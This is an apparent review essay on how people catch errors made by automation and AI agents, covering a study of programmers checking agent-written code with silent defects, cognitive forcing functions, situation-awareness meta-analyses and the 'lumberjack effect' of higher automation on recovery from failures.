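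| Build a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request lower down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Report the status of machines | Kept the first listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | One class starting as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

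Participants' confidence varied little across tasks, although their success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond what the task required. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Other participants tested something relevant that happened to be right. For example, the code for adding up charges handled cancellations correctly, so testing it with a canceled charge didn't show how it handled refunds.

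Dissanayake and colleagues counted 71 cases, and in 35 of them participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. The researchers nonetheless conclude that participants "never produced" such evidence.

| Did the participant produce evidence that could reveal the defect? | Cases | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35 | 26 (74%) |
| No | 36 | 2 (6%) |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants didn't have evidence that revealed the defect. In the other nine, they had the evidence but either didn't recognize what it meant (five cases) or recognized the defect and failed to fix it (four cases).

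Someone who thinks of testing a refund may already suspect that refunds are a problem, or may be a better programmer, so these figures don't show that giving everyone the right test would raise the success rate to 74 percent. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

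Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They weren't typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent on the others, perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Measuring their engagement by how much they typed would have missed any such reading or thinking.

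People had some sense of how carefully they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. But participants' confidence ratings remained high even when they missed the defect. Asking people what they checked may therefore be more informative than asking whether they are sure.

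Success rose from 28 percent in the first round of three tasks to 51 percent in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but the share who produced revealing evidence rose from 42 to 57 percent, an increase that was not statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.078). Seeing the results of their first three solutions between rounds may have taught them to aim their checks better, though practice could also explain the improvement.

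An obvious failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so they are weak evidence about how quickly caution fades.

### Requiring thought before acceptance

Designers can require people to think before they accept an AI system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such requirements, called cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the design, people had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) applied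 the idea to explanations by showing only part of each one, leaving people to work out the rest.

Less overreliance doesn't always mean better decisions, because people may also start rejecting good advice. Suppose there are two options and an adviser is right with probability *r*. A requirement to think first lowers acceptance of wrong advice by *w* percentage points and acceptance of right advice by *c* points. Then:

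change in correct decisions = (1 − *r*)*w* − *rc*

If the adviser is right 60 percent of the time, the requirement improves decisions when *w* is more than 1.5 times *c*. If the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, *w* has to be more than 19 times *c*. A requirement that helps with a poor adviser could therefore make decisions worse with a good one, even before counting the extra time it takes. The requirement might still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

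The coding study gives a reason to doubt that extra thinking time is enough. Most participants were willing to do more than the task required, but many checked the wrong thing. If the system had made them wait before accepting the code, they could have spent the time rereading an example that the code handled correctly.

### What a scientist and AI agents each caught

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three real experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which one scientist directed several AI agents. The agents operated the instrument, analyzed the measurements and chose where on the sample to measure next. One agent also drew live maps of the results. The scientist set the goals and approved changes, and so had control as well as information.

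The researchers kept every message and used an AI model to trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved more than one participant. In the first and third experiments, the scientist caught about as many of the others' errors as the lead agent did. In the second, the scientist caught fewer, and the specialist agents caught many of the lead agent's mistakes about their own programs.

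| Who caught the error | Error | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Measurements stayed 0.05 mm apart although the setting allowed 0.01 mm | Positions on the live map |
| Scientist | The software reported orientations where the data had no valid peak | The fitted results |
| Agents | The scientist said that no data had been collected yet | Files on disk |
| Agents | The scientist gave an inaccurate distance from sample to detector | A calibration measurement |

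The first of these errors resembles the silent defects in the coding study. The lead agent had correctly confirmed that the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm, but the program that chose the positions wasn't applying the setting properly. Looking up the setting would have given the same answer whether or not the program worked, while the map showed what the program had done.

The scientist only had to look at the map, not answer a question about it, because the map already contained the evidence and the scientist knew what spacing to expect. Requiring an answer would be more useful where the display doesn't contain the evidence or where people are likely to overlook it.

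These examples are more informative than the percentages. The audit counted only errors that someone caught, so it doesn't measure how many the scientist or the agents missed. It also covered only one scientist and relied on an AI model to interpret the messages. A human annotator checked samples of the chains linking errors and decisions to people, and confirmed 62 to 86 percent of those sampled.

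### When a check can expose an error

A check can expose an error only if its result depends on whether the error is there. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the code is correct after a check = odds before × P(result if correct) / P(result if defective)

In the coding study, the agent produced correct code and silently defective code equally often, and both passed the supplied checks. The odds that code was correct were therefore even after a pass, although participants didn't know this. For the code that added up charges, rerunning the supplied example would give the expected answer whether or not the code ignored refunds, so the ratio is 1 and repeating the check leaves the odds even. A single run with a charge followed by an equal refund can distinguish the two cases, because the total is zero if the code is correct and positive if it ignores refunds.

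This suggests that interaction helps people catch an error when it makes them produce evidence that bears on that error. Clerical interaction usually doesn't help, since a person can copy or confirm a value without learning that it is wrong. An action can also help people catch one kind of error but not another. A rescuer who has to confirm that each box contains a person may catch a false detection, but she can still miss a person the system didn't box, just as a pilot who checks only the aircraft on her display can miss one that isn't shown.

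Designers seldom know in advance what will go wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding systems could point out which requirements the existing checks leave untested. That would have helped with refunds, provided the list of requirements was complete. If an agent based the list on the same misreading of the task that produced the code, the list could leave out the requirement that the code got wrong.

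Before running the code, a programmer could instead use the original task description to write an example for each requirement, along with the answer she expects. This takes time and might not be worthwhile for a program she will use once. But it could also help in cases like the five where participants didn't recognize a defect that their output revealed. If she has already written that the total should be zero, she is less likely to accept a total of fifty dollars.

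## Does better awareness protect performance when automation fails?

In four cases in the coding study, programmers recognized a silent defect but failed to fix it. Operators can likewise know that the automation is wrong and still get a bad result. If that happens often, interactive displays could improve operators' awareness without making them safer.

### What would count as a demonstration

To show that interaction helps operators catch errors by making them more aware, researchers would have to randomly assign people to interact or observe, so that the groups don't differ in experience. They would have to measure awareness before the error, since a failure can itself make people look around. They would also have to show that interaction improves performance by raising awareness, and not in some other way, such as by slowing down hasty approvals.

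Statisticians call an effect that runs through an intermediate step mediation. In its simplest form:

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*′

Here *a* is how much interaction raises awareness, and *b* is how much performance improves with each extra point of awareness. *c*′ is any effect of interaction on performance that doesn't pass through awareness.

In an invented example, half of a large group of operators label corridors in the damaged building while the other half only watch. Just before the robot recommends a blocked route, everyone takes a freeze probe that scores their awareness out of ten. Labeling raises the average score by 2 points. Within each group, the rejection rate for the route is 4 percentage points higher for each additional point on the probe. The labelers reject the route 11 percentage points more often than the watchers. Awareness seems to account for 2 × 4 = 8 of those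 percentage points, which leaves 3 for everything else.

The estimate of *b* is the least reliable because the experiment randomly assigned labeling, which supports the estimates of *a* and the total, but did not randomly assign awareness scores. Operators who scored higher on the probe may have had more experience, which would also help them reject bad routes. Suppose experience explains half of *b*, so that a point of awareness by itself adds only 2 percentage points. Awareness then accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 percentage points of the benefit, and other effects of labeling account for 7. The total would still be 11, and the data would look the same as if experience explained none of *b*.

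A simple correlation between awareness and performance has this problem too, and it doesn't show which one affects the other. Good performance can improve awareness, because an operator whose robots are all doing well has time to read her screens.

Researchers could estimate *b* better by changing one piece of operators' knowledge at a time. All operators would answer the same number of questions, but only half would be asked about the corridor that is blocked. Both groups would be equally busy and take the same time to approve the route, so the main difference would be whether they knew about that corridor. The question might also hint that something is wrong there, though asking about several corridors would weaken the hint.

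None of the experiments on Mars landings, maps, flight strips, robots or code met all these requirements. Even Endsley and Kaber's box experiment measured awareness and recovery in separate trials. Most of the evidence on awareness and performance is correlational.

### How well awareness predicts performance

Endsley and a group led by Jonathan Bakdash, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, each pooled many of the same correlations but reached different conclusions.

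Endsley's 2021 review covered 243 studies of awareness measures. She reported an average correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT-type freeze probes and 0.41 for SPAM, which leaves the display on. On these figures, both methods predict performance fairly well and to a similar degree.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to Endsley's averages because she had included only correlations that were positive and statistically significant, or nearly so. (Her review was online before its formal publication.) They went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 reported correlations, of which 124 were not significant. Including all 241 lowered the average from 0.46 to 0.29.

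Leaving out nonsignificant results inflates an average because small studies can reach significance only with large correlations. The typical study had 24 participants. By the standard formula, a correlation in a study of that size has to be at least 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. If the true correlation were 0.29, such studies would reach significance only when they overestimated it.

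Endsley also gave each paper a score for predictiveness. A paper got full marks if it contained at least one significant positive correlation, however many others it reported. A study of 24 people has about a 41 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. The typical paper reported three correlations, so its chance of getting full marks was:

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

This assumes the three tests are independent. Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, a paper with ten independent tests would have a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result.

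Endsley selected results because "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". Knowing the battery level shouldn't help an operator spot a fallen shelf, and averaging in such irrelevant pairs will make awareness look less useful than it is. But significance is a poor test of relevance, because selecting by it guarantees that the remaining correlations will be high. It would be better to have people who haven't seen the results judge which facts each task depended on, and then average every correlation for those facts.

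The 0.26 average comes from a later, broader meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues, which included 678 correlations from 77 papers and covered ten measures of awareness. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The table shows what such correlations mean if awareness and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Share of the better-informed half who also perform in the better half |
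|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Low end of the range in the broader meta-analysis | 45% |
| 0.26 | Average in the broader meta-analysis | 58% |
| 0.46 | Endsley's average of selected results | 65% |
| 0.60 | High end of the range in the broader meta-analysis | 70% |

If awareness made no difference, the share would be 50 percent. An average correlation of 0.26 therefore means that knowing who is better informed helps a little to predict who will do well.

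The true relationship could be stronger, because a few probe questions and a few trials give imprecise measures of awareness and performance. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise. If it were 0.6 for awareness and 0.7 for performance (invented but ordinary figures), a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as 0.26. Selective reporting has the opposite effect and makes the relationship look stronger. In 14 of the 38 papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 further correlations that researchers had evidently tested but not reported in detail. Some papers also treated repeated measurements as if they came from different people. One reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant with only 10 participants, although chance could easily produce a correlation that size in so small a sample.

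More recent findings are largely similar. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 effects from 87 studies and describes the link between awareness and task performance as moderate and positive.

Endsley's theory holds that good awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a correlation of 0.26 is consistent with that. The correlation gives less support for treating a better awareness score as proof of a better display. Bakdash and colleagues warn that raising awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and the wide range of correlations they found is the best reason to take this seriously. A designer who sees awareness improve can't tell from the average whether the correlation for her task is 0.60 or zero.

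These meta-analyses also pool many kinds of performance, and awareness may matter more when automation errs and can't make up for what the operator has missed. Sethumadhavan (2009) and Clark and colleagues (2017) studied failures directly and found that people with better awareness took over faster after an automation problem. Those results are also correlations, so differences in ability or alertness could partly explain them.

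Endsley's review also compared the methods' sensitivity, or how well they detected differences such as those between trained and untrained people. SAGAT scored 94 percent, SPAM 64 percent, and other real-time probes 73 percent. According to Bakdash and colleagues, these scores again credited a method for at least one significant result in a study, so methods that produce more separate scores per study have an advantage. A sensitive measure can also detect that a display taught people something without showing that they needed to know it.

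### More automation and worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step or also did later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing the facts.

Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome. They treated conditions as tied if the difference wasn't significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

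| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The evidence for the benefit in routine work is strong (*p* < 0.001). The evidence is weaker for breakdowns (*p* = 0.03) and awareness (*p* = 0.049). Both of these results come from one-tailed tests and would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction.

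If operators recover poorly because they have lost awareness, awareness and recovery should decline in the same experiments. Onnasch and colleagues give results for both in at least six of the 18 experiments. Four of these are the car, box and telerobot experiments and an air traffic study by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005). The other two are Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) and Manzey and colleagues (2012). Dietrich Manzey, one of Onnasch's co-authors, worked on both.

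| Experiment | Tau for recovery | Tau for awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Car navigation | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Telerobot | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Manzey and colleagues | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | −1.00 | 0 |
| Boxes | 0.03 | 0.60 |

Recovery and awareness followed the same pattern in the first four experiments but not in the last two. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, more automation made recovery worse without any detectable loss of awareness. In the box experiment, awareness improved with automation but recovery showed no overall trend. Six experiments are too few to be conclusive, and a zero in the table means only that researchers found no significant difference. Still, the table suggests that lost awareness is not the only reason people recover badly.

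The way Onnasch and colleagues measured awareness makes its link to performance harder to test. They accepted freeze probes and questionnaires, but they also counted missing an automation error or accepting wrong advice as a sign of low awareness, and both are also performance failures. If accepting a bad route counts as low awareness, then awareness will predict who accepts bad routes, regardless of what the operators knew.

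Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was greatest when automation went beyond analyzing information and began choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for recovery was −0.90. Judging by their table of results, though, only two of the six measured recovery, and Manzey worked on both. Onnasch and colleagues explain the finding by the generation effect, in which people who choose actions themselves know the situation better and so take over better when the automation stops. This is close to the hypothesis about interactive displays, except that choosing an action is control. When an operator labels corridors while the robot picks the route, the automation is still choosing the actions.

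### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple tasks, a practice Jamieson and Skraaning had already criticized. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect in a realistic setting, using data from eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

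A computerized system guided the crews through operating procedures, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, the automated procedure couldn't continue, and the crew had to deal with the valve. More automation didn't significantly affect their workload or how well they dealt with the valve. Their awareness scores rose with automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts they should fall.

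Awareness rose in this result, but performance under failure did not improve, which would also weaken the link between awareness and performance if taken at face value. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give several reasons not to do so in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

Wickens and colleagues' best objection is that the awareness measure partly tests general knowledge of the plant. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also gave their ratings after the crew had dealt with the failure, so a high score might reflect what they had learned from it.

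Wickens and colleagues also object that the valve failed, not the procedure system, and that a system that keeps working might well help crews respond to a stuck valve. This objection is less convincing, because the automated procedure did stop and leave the crew to continue. Real automation often fails this way, when something it depends on breaks. But the system gave the crews no wrong advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether aware operators reject bad recommendations.

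The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show the full trade-off between routine work and failures. With only eight crews, a comparison of two versions of the system would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), the two researchers stood by their skeptical conclusion and added data from two more scenarios, which again showed no significant effect of automation on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). These results make a large effect in this control room less likely, but they don't address the problem with the awareness measure.

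The nuclear crews, however, reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave this too little weight. By contrast, the pilots with moving maps and the controllers who monitored traffic didn't notice what they had lost. The nuclear crews may have sensed a risk that the scenarios didn't reveal, or they may have disliked an unfamiliar system.

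The nuclear experiment is a good reason not to assume that the lumberjack effect applies to every control room. It is much weaker evidence that awareness doesn't help, because it probably didn't measure what the crews knew about the valve when they needed to act.

### When an operator knows more than she needs

Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, question the assumption in most awareness research that more awareness is better. They interviewed 16 people who regularly worked with robots, in fields ranging from disaster response and mine inspection to farming and surgery. From the interviews, they distinguished the awareness a person has at a given moment from the awareness the person needs at that moment.

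The awareness an operator needs depends on the surroundings, the task and the abilities of the rest of the team. She may need to know almost nothing while a robot crosses an empty hall that it can handle alone, but a great deal once it enters a corridor full of debris. CSIRO, the Australian science agency, summarizes its own study in *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), which lists five kinds of gap between required and actual awareness and the main problems they cause.

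| Gap | What it might look like in the damaged building | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | She realizes a minute late that the robot needs help | Delayed action |
| Loss | She stops following the robot and never sees that it needs help | Missed action |
| Inaccuracy | She thinks the shelf is a shadow | Faulty or unnecessary action |
| Incompleteness | She sees the robot stop but doesn't know why | Confusion |
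| Excess | She tracks every room while the robot crosses an empty hall | Unnecessary mental load and fatigue |

Interviews can show that experienced operators recognize these problems, but not how often each one occurs or how much harm excess awareness does. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment on unmanned vehicles in which awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. If questions about empty rooms add to an operator's workload, she could end up knowing less about the one corridor that matters.

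The idea of required awareness may also help explain the weak correlations. Suppose a freeze probe asks about twelve facts, and the operator needs three of them to catch the next error. If she knows nine of the twelve, and which nine is a matter of chance, the probability that she knows all three is:

(9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 0.38

If a test of awareness covers twelve facts and only three matter when the automation fails, an operator who knows eleven of the twelve has a 75 percent chance of knowing all three, so a higher score does help. But an operator who knows only those three would be fully prepared and score 3 out of 12, the same as someone who knows three useless facts.

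Required awareness is hard to use in a design, though, because it depends on what the robot will get wrong. While the robot marks the blocked corridor as open, nothing in its behavior or on the display gives the operator cause for concern. She needs to know about the shelf then, but she may find out only when the robot reaches it. An interface designed to require less attention whenever the robot seemed to be working well would therefore remove her protection against silent errors. It would be safer to base required awareness on what could go wrong in a place, such as a corridor full of objects below the scanner's beam, than on the robot's confidence.

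### When awareness can protect performance

Awareness can prevent harm from an automation error only if the error is visible in the world state. Even then, the error may show up in only one place, such as a corner of the camera picture, and the operator has to know about that place.

The operator also needs enough time to act after the sign appears. She can stop the robot if she sees an unstable shelf a minute before the robot reaches it, but if the shelf comes into view only when the robot is already beside it, she may understand the danger and still be too late. Anticipating the problem is especially valuable here because it gives her more time than noticing it when it happens.

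The operator also needs the authority to act. If she can mark a corridor as blocked but the robot follows its own plan anyway, her knowledge can't change the outcome. She may have that authority formally but not in practice, for example if her employer expects her to explain every stop but never asks about a wrong approval.

Finally, the operator needs the skill to respond effectively. In the simulated tunnels, many novices noticed early that the robot was in trouble but then told it to go somewhere it couldn't reach. Training in how to free a robot would have helped them more than a better view of it.

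The second Mars experiment met these conditions unusually well, which may be why agreement with wrong advice fell so clearly there. The screen showed the relevant weather, and participants had unlimited time, made the final decision themselves and needed no special skill to make it.

A rough calculation shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose, in an invented case, that 80 percent of errors are visible. Of those, 70 percent leave enough time to act. The operator has authority over 90 percent of the remaining errors and the skill to deal with 80 percent of those. Then, even if she recognized every error she could, she would prevent:

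0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 40 percent

If the operator recognizes half of these preventable errors, she prevents about 20 percent of all errors. With a display that raised her recognition to 75 percent, she would prevent about 30 percent.

Suppose the robot moves faster, so only 20 percent of visible errors leave her enough time to act. The same improvement in recognition would raise the share she prevents from about 6 to 9 percent. If the robot paused before risky moves, so that 40 percent of visible errors left enough time, the share would rise from about 6 to 12 percent even if her awareness stayed the same.
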